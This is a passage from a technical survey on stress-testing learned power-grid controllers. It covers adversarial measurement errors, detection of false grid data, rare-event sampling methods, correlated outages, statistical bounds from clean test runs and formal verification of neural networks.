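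Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on an L2RPN topology task, where deliberately chosen measurement errors cut average survival from 18 steps to 5. This is weak evidence, because a controller that lasts only 18 steps (an hour and a half) with true readings is already failing. The published standard deviation for random errors must also be wrong. It is 495 steps around an average of 14, but 200 runs with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 204.

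### Three adversaries on a 14-bus grid

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested congestion control in Grid2Op more systematically. They wanted numerical measures because the EU's AI Act requires robustness without saying in detail how to assess it. They ran 35 episodes on a 14-bus grid, each lasting up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks. Three adversaries, which they call perturbation agents, corrupted the readings. One did so at random, one followed gradients, and one was trained by reinforcement learning. The adversarial examples could change a reading by at most 10%.

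Random faults with a probability of 20% left survival near 95% of normal, but the trained adversary reduced survival, reward and reward per action to below 30% of normal. For an episode that would otherwise run its full four weeks, 30% of normal survival is a little over eight days.

Survival and total reward are not independent results, because a run that ends early has less time to collect rewards. Reward per action adds information because a shorter run also contains fewer actions. If reward per action drops sharply too, the controller got less out of each intervention as well as having less time to intervene.

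The gap between the trained adversary and the others is hard to interpret because the trained adversary had more options. Besides making small changes, it could set values to zero or replace them with very large ones, so the test doesn't show how much of the damage came from a better strategy and how much from larger errors. Running the trained adversary again with only the small changes would separate the two. García and colleagues traced a Pareto front between damage and the amount of corruption on other tasks, but Tjhay and colleagues' test doesn't give one because they simplified a multi-objective attack to a single objective.

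#### Robustness and resilience

Tjhay and colleagues distinguish robustness, which is how little the corrupted readings change the controller's decisions and rewards, from resilience, which is how well the controller recovers after its performance has dropped.

A controller can be robust without being resilient, or the reverse. Suppose that false readings lead one controller to split a substation, and its reward falls by half for three steps until it reverses the change. Another loses only a tenth of its reward but never recovers it. The first is less robust but more resilient. Measuring only survival would miss this difference if both controllers reached the end of the episode. Although the adversary changes only the readings, the controller's mistaken actions change the grid, so when the readings are correct again, the controller may have to recover from a layout it would never have chosen.

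### Counting changed actions

The measure that best separates Tjhay and colleagues' adversaries is how often a corrupted reading changes the controller's action. The trained adversary changed about 53 actions per 1,000 steps and the gradient-based one about 1.7. With five-minute steps, that is one changed action every hour and a half, compared with one every two days. (A rate is fairer than a total, since the trained adversary's episodes end much sooner.)

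The size of a measurement error is a poor substitute for its effect on the controller's decisions, because many topology controllers do nothing until a line's load passes a threshold. If the threshold is 95%, a 10% error that raises a reading from 60% to 66% has no effect, but an error of just over 4% that raises it from 92% to 96% triggers an intervention. An adversary allowed errors of up to 10% can therefore use the full amount at every step without changing a decision.

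Counting changed actions also has a weakness, because it treats every change as equally important. Chen and colleagues found that their topology controller gave its top few actions very similar values, which made its choice easy to change. Some of those changes probably did little harm, since they only replaced one reasonable action with another. The count is therefore most useful alongside a measure of damage.

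The 2026 study *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* also shows that larger errors are not necessarily more dangerous. Its learned controller sets inverters, capacitors, transformer taps and batteries on a 123-bus distribution network once an hour. The adversary has full access to the controller and can shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1 per unit, or 10% of the normal voltage. The study tests two attacks. The fast gradient sign method calculates a harmful direction once and takes one large step, while projected gradient descent takes 20 smaller steps. The results below are for a controller with no adversarial training, over 50 one-day episodes.

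| | No attack | Single step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Altered readings at the maximum shift | – | 92.1% | 43.9% |

The 20-step attack caused 81% more violations than the single-step attack while pushing far fewer readings to the limit. The share of readings at the limit doesn't establish the study's conclusion that the 20-step attack's errors were less than half as large, because the remaining readings could be just below the limit. The direction of the errors is a better explanation for the extra violations. The 20-step attack reduced the controller's estimate of its chosen action's value by 1.88 on average, twice as much as the single-step attack.

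The ranking of the two attacks reverses if damage is measured by lost reward. The reward combines voltage deviations with power losses and the cost of operating equipment, so an attack can lower it without pushing more buses outside their limits. An adversary that maximised lost reward would have chosen the single-step attack, even though the other is worse for customers' voltage. This is a good reason to keep the objectives separate in a stress test.

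#### Training against one attack and testing with another

The study then trained one controller against each attack and tested both controllers against both attacks.

| Attack in training | Attack in test | Average reward | Voltage violations | Switches per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | Single step | −9.43 | 0 | 7.58 |
| Single step | 20 steps | −10.35 | 257 | 7.18 |
| 20 steps | Single step | −9.16 | 0 | 8.69 |
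| 20 steps | 20 steps | −8.49 | 0 | 6.24 |

Training on the 20-step attack protected the controller fully against the weaker single-step attack, though the controller switched 39% more than it did under the 20-step attack. Training on the single-step attack gave only partial protection against the 20-step attack. A tester who used only the single-step attack would have passed both controllers with no violations.

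The untrained controller is a weak baseline for judging the improvement. It had 650 violations even without an attack, and both adversarially trained controllers earned higher rewards than it did on true readings, so part of their advantage may come from better training in general. Both attacks follow gradients under the same limit, so the zeros in the table are little evidence of how the controllers would perform against an adversary that plans over many steps, like the one Tjhay and colleagues trained.

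### Whether a 10% change escapes detection

Tjhay and colleagues take their 10% limit from *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) and assume that smaller changes go undetected. Chen and colleagues make a similar assumption about their 5% limit. If these assumptions are wrong, the tests may count attacks that a control room would have filtered out before they reached the controller.

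Control rooms usually check readings against one another with a method called state estimation. As Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, explain, it finds the grid state that best fits all the readings, then measures the remaining disagreement:

$$J = \sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the difference between reading $i$ and the value that the estimated state implies, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's normal error. If $J$ exceeds a threshold, the operator treats the data as suspect.

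Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a substation on one line and leave on two others, 60 on one and 40 on the other, and each meter has a normal error of 1 megawatt. The three readings have to balance.

| Reported flows (MW) | Largest change | $J$ | Alarm (threshold 3.84)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in, 60 and 40 out | None | 0 | No |
| 100 in, 66 and 40 out | 10% | 12 | Yes |
| 150 in, 90 and 60 out | 50% | 0 | No |
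| 100 in, 0 and 40 out | 100% | 1,200 | Yes |

A 10% change to one reading sets off the alarm, but a 50% change to all three doesn't, because the flows still balance. (On a full grid, the altered readings would also have to agree with the meters at neighbouring substations.) A percentage limit is therefore the wrong criterion, because a limit of 10% allows errors that the check would catch and excludes larger ones that it would miss. The last row shows that the check would easily catch a trained adversary that set a single reading to zero.

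Experiments support the first half of this argument. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the single-step gradient method on neural networks that look for falsified grid data. As the errors grew, the disagreement between readings passed the alarm threshold before the attack succeeded often enough to be useful. A controller may be easier to mislead than these detectors, but the physical check is the same, and an adversary that shifts each reading separately will tend to set it off. Researchers have built attacks that are consistent with the physics and pass the check, although Zografopoulos and colleagues report that making them succeed more often generally weakens their physical effect.

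Li and colleagues provide evidence for the second half. On benchmark grids of 14 to 118 buses, they tested small, coordinated errors that evaded the standard check and several machine-learning detectors but could shift the estimated state far from its true value. Their own detector caught these errors more reliably. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, argue that the disagreement between readings already contains enough information to expose many attacks, and that these attacks are missed because the threshold is fixed. They trained a decision rule on one grid layout, and it kept an F1 score (which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms) above 0.98 on other layouts. A detector trained on raw readings failed when the layout changed. This matters for topology control because the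 controller itself constantly changes the layout.

Instead of using the percentage limit, a tester can pass every corrupted set of readings through the state estimator and discard those that raise an alarm. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) describes attacks on a learned load-shedding controller that were subject to load and voltage limits, and attacks on a model that assesses grid stability that used the bad-data check as an objective. A search with $J$ as an objective would show how much damage is possible at each level of detectability. The tester should add any other checks the control room uses. For instance, Wan et al. (2022), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Emergency Control*, propose correcting observations according to the distance between successive states, which should work better against a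 sudden jump than a slow drift.

Tests of sensor faults should keep the cases in which the fault is detected. A broken meter's errors aren't chosen to evade detection, and once the operator rejects its reading, the controller has to work with an estimate or a missing value.

The check also depends on redundant measurements. If the meter on the 40-megawatt line were missing, any pair of values from the other two meters would be consistent, so no error in them could raise an alarm. Transmission grids usually have redundant measurements, but on a low-voltage grid like the one Hoppe and colleagues used, with readings from a tenth of the buses, even a very large error might go undetected.

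## Estimating how often a controller would fail

The tests described so far show that certain outages and false readings make learned controllers fail. An operator also needs to know how often such failures would happen in service. The share of failing episodes in an adversarial search doesn't measure this, because the adversary picks scenarios that look dangerous. A better adversary raises the share even when the controller has not changed.

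The failure rate is the probability of failure when scenarios occur as often as the tester's model of disturbances predicts. The direct way to estimate it is to draw $n$ scenarios at random from the model and count the failures. If the true rate is $\mu$, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of $\mu$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{n\mu}}.$$

For a failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes, estimating the failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million episodes. If each episode covers a week and each step takes a hundredth of a second to compute, that is 233 days of computing. *The impact of a network split on cascading failure processes* (2017) describes the same problem for simulated blackouts and names two remedies, importance sampling and splitting.

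### Importance sampling

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ under the tester's model, and let $c(x)$ be 1 if the controller fails in it and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

$$\mu = \sum_x p(x)\,c(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x).$$

The second form multiplies and divides by $q(x)$, a different distribution that the tester is free to choose. It is the average of $\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}c(x)$ over scenarios drawn from $q$. The tester can therefore draw from a distribution rich in failures and correct for it by giving each failure the weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

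$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c(x_i).$$

Suppose one week in 1,000 brings a storm, and the controller fails in a tenth of storm weeks and never in an ordinary week. The true failure rate is 0.0001. The tester makes half of the episodes storm weeks.

| | Ordinary week | Storm week |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the model | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Probability in the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
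| Weight of a failure | 1.998 | 0.002 |

Of 1,000 episodes, about 500 have a storm and about 50 end in failure. This failure rate of 5% is 500 times the true rate, but each failure has a weight of 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 14%. Random sampling would need about 526,000 episodes to be as precise.

#### When a few weights decide the result

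The example works because the tester was right about ordinary weeks. Suppose the controller also fails in one ordinary week out of 20,000, which raises the true rate to 0.00015. In 97.5% of tests, the 500 ordinary episodes contain no such failure, and the estimate stays at about 0.0001, a third too low. In the other 2.5%, a single failure with a weight of 1.998 makes the estimate about 14 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests is correct, but hardly any single test comes close to the true rate. The standard error does not reveal the problem, because it is still about 14% in a test with no ordinary failures.

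Concentrating harder on storms makes this worse. If 99% of the episodes have a storm, a failure in an ordinary week has a weight of about 100. Such a failure turns up in one test out of 2,000, and the estimated failure rate from that test is 10%. If every episode has a storm, ordinary failures never turn up, and the estimate is too low on average as well. For an unbiased estimate, $q(x)$ must be above zero for every scenario the model allows that can end in failure. The tester also has to know $q(x)$ to calculate the weights. An evolutionary search usually has no formula for the probability of reaching a given scenario, so the tester can't simply reweight its results afterwards.

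*Importance sampling the union of rare events* (Owen, Maximov and Chertkov, 2017) describes two common ways for such estimates to go wrong: drawing no failures at all and giving some draws extreme weights. Its method avoids both on a simplified grid model with no learned controller. The method starts with the separate probability of breaking each limit. It picks one limit at random, in proportion to these probabilities, draws a grid state that breaks it, and counts how many limits, $S$, that state breaks. The estimate is the sum of the separate probabilities multiplied by the average of $1/S$. If the probabilities add up to 0.003 and the average of $1/S$ is 0.9, the estimate is 0.0027. Every draw is a failure, and the largest weight is at most the smallest weight multiplied by the number of limits.

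With 10,000 samples, Owen and colleagues estimated a failure probability below $10^{-22}$ to within about 0.24%, on a model with 5,772 limits. That precision applies to the model, which assumes linear power flow and Gaussian fluctuations. If the model drew a new grid state every second, this failure would happen less than once in 300 trillion years, so almost any cause of failure that the model leaves out would be more likely. The method also needs a formula for each way of failing, which exists for a line limit in a linear model but not for a learned controller's mistakes.

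Without a formula for $q$, the tester can adjust it step by step. In the cross-entropy method, the tester draws scenarios, keeps those that come closest to failure, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025) uses this method to estimate the probability that a line stays overloaded for longer than a set time after an outage. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) relates such methods to the search for the most likely failure, because that failure indicates where $q$ should concentrate its probability. But a distribution built around only one failure would undersample the others and give them huge weights when they do appear.

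### Splitting

Splitting divides a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. The tester needs a measure of how close the grid is to failure, such as the load on its most heavily loaded line, and a few levels of that measure to mark the steps.

1. Run 1,000 episodes with random disturbances, and save the grid's state whenever an episode first reaches the lowest level, for example 90% of the line's limit.
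2. Start 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states, again with random disturbances, and save the states that reach the next level.
3. Repeat until the last level, which is the failure itself.
4. Multiply the fractions of runs that reached each level.

If a tenth of the runs succeed at each of four levels, the failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. This estimate takes 4,000 runs, most of them shorter than an episode. With 4,000 random episodes, the chance of seeing even one failure would be only about a third. The disturbances keep their natural probabilities, so the estimate doesn't rely on weights that could be wrong.

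The measure still has to rise before the failure, so splitting on line load would help little with voltage collapse, or with a single rare fault that takes the grid straight from normal operation to a blackout. The simulator must also be able to save and restore the controller's internal memory along with the state of the grid. *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (2016) cites two studies that used splitting to simulate blackouts, but applies importance sampling sequentially to cascades instead.

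### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo collects a representative set of failures. It starts from one known failure and repeats the following steps.

1. Change the current scenario slightly and simulate the result.
2. If the controller survives, reject the change and count the current failure again.
3. If the controller fails, move to the new scenario with probability $\min(1,\, p(x_{\text{new}})/p(x_{\text{old}}))$. Otherwise count the current failure again.

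In the long run, the chain visits failures in proportion to their probability, provided that each change is as likely as its reverse and the chain can reach every failure. A type that makes up 60% of all failures under the model will then make up about 60% of the sample. The tester learns what a typical failure looks like but not how often failures happen, because the chain samples from $p(x)c(x)/\mu$ and $\mu$ cancels out of the ratio of two probabilities used in step 3.

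Some useful questions can be answered without $\mu$. In *Frequency violations from random disturbances*, Moriarty, Vogrinc and Zocca (2018) designed a sampler for disturbances that make the grid's frequency change too fast. It can show which generator is most likely to disconnect, or how probable several violations are once one has occurred. It also works when the disturbances are correlated.

Small changes can leave the chain stuck in one group of failures if harmless scenarios separate that group from the rest. *Analysis of Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Goodridge, Lakshminarayana and Few, 2022) uses a "skipping sampler" to cross the harmless scenarios between groups. When a change leads to a harmless scenario, the sampler keeps moving in the same direction, by random distances, until it reaches a failure or runs out of attempts. On a six-node test grid with conventional protection,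 60,000 proposals produced about 10,500 failures.

That 17.5% is the share of proposals that the sampler accepted, not a failure rate. Shorter steps would usually raise it without any change to the grid. Goodridge and colleagues compare it with a range of 15% to 48%, which they cite as efficient for exploring a distribution. They also assume that disturbances at different nodes are independent and lognormally distributed. A different assumption would change which failures count as typical, but not how the sampler works.

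### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Efficient sampling requires a rough idea of where the failures are, but a good controller fails too rarely to provide one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) learned where failures were likely from weaker versions of the same agent. They tested a simulated car, which fails by hitting a wall, and a simulated humanoid robot, which fails by falling. The median robot agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, but earlier versions had fallen much more often during training.

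The researchers trained a neural network on those earlier episodes to predict the probability of failure, $f(x)$, from the starting condition $x$, such as the shape of the track or the robot's pose. They also gave the network the agent's stage of training, so that it could distinguish a difficult start from a weak agent.

To find a failure, they drew 1,000 starting conditions for the car or 10,000 for the robot, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk $f(x)$, and repeated this until the agent failed. They estimated the failure rate by importance sampling, drawing starting conditions from their usual distribution, keeping each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and weighting each failure in proportion to $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$. The square root gives the lowest variance because chance still affects the episode after it starts. Sampling in proportion to $f(x)$ would too rarely test starts from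 which failure is unlikely but possible.

| Task | Agent | Random episodes | Episodes with the predictor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure | Robot | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate | Car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the failure rate | Robot | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents, so the savings don't exactly match the ratios. Estimating the robot's failure rate took about 450 times as many episodes as finding one failure, because the sample has to cover every common kind of failure. The estimate only had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, so a true rate of 1 in 10,000 could come out as 1 in 30,000. Random testing still needed more episodes to meet this loose standard than the robot needed for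 training.

The estimate is unbiased if $f(x)$ is above zero wherever the agent can fail, but a poor predictor makes the test less efficient. And if the predictor gives some kind of failure far too low a probability, a test of limited length will usually underestimate the failure rate, as in the example of the ordinary weeks. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this and describe some safeguards. Training on weaker agents tends to make $f(x)$ too high, which is the safer error, and the robot's predictor raises its estimate for poses unlike those in its training data. The tester can also run random episodes in parallel and use their result if they contain several failures, which at most doubles the number of episodes.

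The safeguards are less help if the finished agent fails in new ways. As an alternative, the researchers reran every start that had caused a failure in training. This found no failures for one robot agent, which had learned to handle those starts but still failed from others. The last version of an agent is also not always the safest, as reliability did not rise steadily with training across 50 versions of the robot agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the versions and so could not rank them, while the predictor helped select one that was over three times as reliable.

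Uesato and colleagues choose only the starting condition and leave the rest of the episode to chance. If a grid tester did the same, a second line outage later in the week would remain as rare as before. A predictor for grid tests would therefore have to take the whole week's schedule of disturbances as its input, and training it on that many combinations would probably require far more failures.

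### Ten contingencies survived, and a million tried

Random sampling also reveals when an adversarial search has stopped too early. Dawson and Fan (2023) show this in conventional grid optimisation, with no learned controller, in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help*. They tested a dispatch, a plan for generator output and voltage that should keep the grid within its limits even after an outage. An optimiser and an adversary took turns, the first improving the dispatch against ten contingencies and the second making those contingencies worse, until the process converged.

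The finished dispatch for a 14-bus network survived all ten contingencies the adversary had predicted. Dawson and Fan then tested it on a million random contingencies, and 17.7% of them violated voltage or power limits. (Elsewhere they describe the 17.7% as contingencies worse than any the adversary had predicted, which need not be the same set.) They suggest that the adversary, which followed gradients, could get stuck at a local maximum, and that the dispatch could overfit to the ten contingencies. Testing just 20 random contingencies would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one violation.

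The 17.7% failure rate applies only to the distribution from which the random contingencies were drawn. The paper's example of such a distribution gives every line an independent 5% probability of failure. If the million contingencies followed it, the grid in the test was in much worse condition than a normal one. In the outage records described below, a line fails 0.92 times a year on average, so each outage would have to last about 20 days for the line to be out 5% of the time.

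#### Risk-adjusted severity

An adversary that maximises severity alone would disconnect every line. To prevent this, Dawson and Fan define risk-adjusted severity as a sum, instead of the product of loss and probability:

$$S_r = S + \log p_0(y),$$

where $S$ combines the cost of generation with a large penalty for every violated limit, and $p_0(y)$ is the probability of contingency $y$. The adversary can then decide for itself how many lines to disconnect. With an independent 5% probability per line, adding one more complete outage lowers the logarithm by 2.9, so it is worthwhile only if it raises $S$ by more than that. The size of the penalty therefore determines how much probability counts. This is a weighted sum of two objectives, and maximising it can miss the same scenarios on the Pareto front as any other weighted sum.

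The remedy is to sample contingencies in proportion to $e^{S_r} = p_0(y)\,e^{S}$ instead of searching for the maximum. The sampler is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo in which each step combines a move along the gradient with random noise, so the chain can leave a local maximum. The same kind of step updates the dispatch.

None of the million random contingencies was worse for the new dispatch than the worst one the sampler had predicted. Violations were 7 to 11 times rarer for each number of outages from one to four, but roughly 2% of random contingencies would still be in violation. The new dispatch was also more expensive to run on average. The method took 142 seconds on the 14-bus network and 1,438 seconds on a 57-bus network, about ten times as long for four times as many buses. Dawson and Fan leave networks of practical size to future work. The factor $e^{S}$ also makes severe contingencies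 more common in the sample than under $p_0$, so the share of failures in the sample can't be used as a failure rate.

### Two lines and one storm

All of these methods take the probabilities of disturbances as given. Suppose that two lines each fail with probability 0.001 in any week, and that the controller fails only when it loses both. If the outages are independent, this happens with probability 0.000001, or about once in 19,000 years. Now suppose that a storm arrives with probability 0.001 in any week and disables each line with probability 0.3. The storm disables both lines with probability 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00009, which is 90 times as high, so the controller fails about once in 210 years. Each line can still have an overall failure probability of 0.001, so an analyst could not detect the difference from separate records for the two lines.

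Real outages are correlated to a similar degree. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, analysed 14 years of records from a North American utility with 614 lines. In 8.4% of initial events, two outages occurred within about a minute. At 368 events a year, independent outages would coincide this closely at most 0.2% of the time, so double outages were at least 40 times as common as chance would produce.

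Weather-related events and other events began with similar numbers of outages, so storms were not the main reason that lines failed together. In 55% of the double outages, the two lines met at one substation, compared with 2% for lines drawn at random in proportion to how often they fail. Dobson and colleagues think a likely cause is protective equipment that disconnects two lines for certain faults. Weather made more difference after the initial outages, when each outage was followed by an average of 0.55 further outages in weather-related events and 0.13 in the others. Some of those further outages were probably separate storm damage, because the method counts any outage that follows another within an hour as part of the same event.

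Zhou, Dobson and Wang (2022), in *The most frequent N-k line outages occur in motifs*, found the same pattern in records from the Bonneville Power Administration, a US transmission operator. Dobson worked on both studies and the records may overlap, so the two may not be independent evidence. Of 392 double outages, 81% involved lines that share a substation, although only 1.5% of all possible pairs do. A pair that shares a substation was about 270 times as likely to fail together as one that does not. A model that gives every double outage the same probability, as the 2018 screening study did with $\pi^2$, ignores this difference.

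A list of 10,000 multiple outages based on these patterns included 82% of those that occurred in the next five years, compared with 10% for a random list of the same length. The patterns are necessary because the records are too sparse to give a probability for each pair of lines. At least 99.7% of the pairs never failed together in the 14 years analyzed. Even single lines fail only about once a year, so *Bayesian estimates of transmission line outage rates that consider line dependencies* (Zhou, Cruise and colleagues, 2020) improves the estimate for each line by using data from related lines.

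The largest storms cause far more than two outages. According to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), hurricanes Helene and Milton caused more than 400 outages of transmission equipment in 2024. Power plants can also fail together. Goggin (2026), in testimony from March, quotes findings by the market monitor of the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, that gas plants had an average outage rate of 25% in the previous winter and that their outages were "fairly correlated with weather events". A test that draws generator outages independently would make losing many plants in one cold spell look almost impossible.

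A tester who is unsure about the correlations can use the same simulations to calculate the failure rate under several models. The controller's response to a scenario doesn't depend on how likely the scenario is, so only the weights change. This works well only if the test included many double outages. If the tester had drawn the two lines' outages independently, a million weeks would contain about one double outage, and it would have a weight of about 90 under the storm model.

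## What a passed stress test proves

A stress test may also end without finding a failure. To conclude from this that the controller is safe on the real grid, the tester needs four premises:

- The simulator is right, so that any failure on the real grid would also occur in simulation. Grid2Op balances generation and load by itself, so a controller tested there can't fail on frequency, whatever it does.
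- The disturbance set is complete. In the 2026 competition, unannounced outages could strike only 22 of the 186 lines, so a clean result says nothing about sudden outages on the others.
- The search is exhaustive, so that if some allowed sequence of disturbances causes a failure, the search finds it.
- The controller is unchanged, so that the version in service is the one the tester froze.

The conclusion fails if any of these is false. Dawson and Fan's dispatch survived every contingency its adversary had predicted, but it still broke limits in 17.7% of random contingencies in the same simulator because the adversary's search was not exhaustive.

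Records of real blackouts can test the simulator and the disturbance set. Random runs and formal verification check only whether the search missed something. Comparing the installed software with the tested version shows whether the controller is unchanged, but a controller that keeps learning in service is designed to change.

### How many clean runs are enough

Random testing replaces the premise of an exhaustive search with a statement about probability. As before, $n$ independent episodes are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the failure rate per episode. The tester can reject any failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely:

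$$(1-p)^n < 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) < \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the condition becomes $p > 3/n$. After $n$ episodes without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

For example, 10,950 clean day-long episodes, or thirty years of simulated operation, give a bound of one failure in 3,650 days, or less than one in ten years on average. Running them takes about nine hours on one processor at a hundredth of a second per five-minute step. A controller that completed all 208 week-long scenarios of the 2026 final would only have shown that it fails less than once in 16 months.

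The 95% means that a controller with a true rate of one failure in ten years would pass this test only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the controller is safe. If a developer tests 20 versions that all fail at that rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The 95% holds only if the tester sets the number of episodes in advance and counts every failure. With one failure, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the ten-year claim needs about 17,300 episodes.

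Test episodes can easily fail to be independent. If the 10,950 episodes reuse the same 100 days of weather with different outages, a failure that depends only on the weather has only 100 chances to appear, so the bound for it is 3% a day.

### Clean runs chosen by an adversary

The derivation above doesn't apply to scenarios chosen by an adversary, because each scenario depends on the results of earlier ones and the adversary doesn't draw them from the model of disturbances. Surviving 10,950 of them is therefore not necessarily stronger evidence than surviving 10,950 random ones, even though the adversary is trying to cause a failure. If the search is guided by line loading and the controller's weakness is voltage collapse, the search can run indefinitely without finding a failure, even if the controller fails often in ordinary operation.

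Importance sampling does earn a bound, because its scenarios are independent and come from a known distribution. If $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight $p(x)/q(x)$ of any scenario, the true failure rate is at most $w_{\max}$ times the rate under $q$. A clean test therefore gives

$$\mu < \frac{3\,w_{\max}}{n}.$$

In the earlier storm example, half of the test episodes were storm weeks, so the largest weight was about 2 and the bound was $6/n$. With 99% storm weeks, the bound is $300/n$. Concentrating on storms makes failures easier to find, but passing the test then proves less about the controller overall.

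For most adversaries $q$ is unknown, so the simplest solution is to use the adversary to find failures and a separate set of random episodes to get the bound. A tester could also plant known weaknesses in copies of the controller and count how many the adversary finds. That would measure how good the search is, at least for weaknesses like the planted ones.

### Guarantees in the limit, and coverage

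Some search algorithms are proven to converge, meaning that the chance of missing a failure falls to zero as the number of runs grows without limit. An evolutionary search can have this property if its random changes can always reach every scenario, and a search over a finite tree can have it if it never stops trying any disturbance.

Random sampling will also eventually find any failure that has a positive probability $p$ per episode, because the chance of missing it in $n$ independent episodes, $(1-p)^n$, tends to zero as $n$ grows. A convergence proof therefore doesn't show that an adversary is better than random sampling, or how much a finite test has missed. If a failure has a probability of one in a million per episode, a test of 10,950 random episodes will miss it about 99% of the time.

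Coverage is the share of possible scenarios that a test visited, but it depends on how the tester counts scenarios. On the 186-line network, 10,950 episodes with a different pair of outages in each would cover 64% of the 17,205 pairs. If each outage's start time within a week also counts, there are about 70 billion combinations, and the same test covers 0.000016% of them. A quality-diversity search can instead measure the share of cells that contain a scenario, but an empty cell may mean either that no such scenario exists or that the search didn't find one.

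High coverage proves that a controller is safe only if similar scenarios have similar outcomes. Let $m(x)$ be the safety margin in scenario $x$, such as the smallest spare capacity on any line, and suppose that moving a distance $r$ away from $x$ changes the margin by at most $Lr$. If a test shows that $m(x)$ is greater than $Lr$, no scenario within distance $r$ of $x$ can fail, and enough such tests would rule out failure everywhere.

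A grid usually has no useful value of $L$, because a tiny change that crosses a threshold can alter the whole episode. The number of tests also grows very fast. Setting 11 loads to five levels each gives 49 million combinations, before counting any outages.

### Repairing a controller on the failures found

Developers normally retrain a controller on the failures a search finds. Those scenarios are no longer a fair test, because the controller may have learned to handle them but still fail in others, as one of Uesato and colleagues' robot agents did.

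Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, kept the cases they used for retraining separate from those they used for testing. They trained neural networks to classify grid states as safe or unsafe, then looked for small input changes that led to a wrong answer. For a 9-bus grid, they found 1,152 such cases by starting from the training data, added them to that data and retrained. On 1,500 other states not used in training, accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, and the share of states that the network could misclassify after an input change of up to 10% fell from 2.9% to 0.9%.

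A stress tester can hold back some of the failures in the same way, but this works only if they differ in kind from the failures used for the repair. A search often returns many near-duplicates, so a new search with a new adversary is safer. The repair also changes the controller, so clean random runs of the old version no longer count towards the new version's bound.

### Proving properties of a neural network

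Formal verification can show that a search has missed nothing, because it covers every input in a range at once. Most of the networks in this research consist of simple units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once it is known which units are active, the whole network is a linear function. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis give each unit a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not, and pass the network to an optimiser as a set of constraints. To check a state $x_{\text{ref}}$ that the network classifies as safe, the optimiser solves

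$$\min_x \; \left(y_{\text{safe}} - y_{\text{unsafe}}\right) \quad \text{subject to } \lVert x - x_{\text{ref}}\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $y_{\text{safe}}$ and $y_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the network's scores for the two answers. If the minimum is positive, no change of up to $\varepsilon$ in any of the inputs can alter the classification.

Their networks had three layers of 50 units for grids of 9 and 14 buses, and four layers of 100 for one of the 162-bus cases. A laptop could not check the 162-bus network in 50 minutes with all its connections in place. Setting 80% of the connection weights to zero made the check manageable and hardly changed the network's accuracy.

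These proofs are about the network's output, which may be wrong. Proofs about the physical result are harder because the power-flow equations are nonlinear. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) cite an earlier attempt to find the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid, a problem the optimiser had not solved after five hours. They instead solve an easier problem for learned power-flow models of grids with 14 to 200 buses. Its answer is never below the true worst error but may be well above it.

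Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, extended verification to 793 buses. Their neural networks have three layers of up to 250 units and predict the cheapest way to run the grid for a given demand. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits on each layer's output. Where the limits are too loose to be conclusive, it splits the problem into smaller cases. They also used a faster version of the verifier during training to penalise large worst-case violations. The table shows results for the 793-bus network that predicts voltages, in per-unit values.

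| Limit and type of training | Largest violation in 5,000 tests | Verified upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage, ordinary training | 0.01 | 53.0 |
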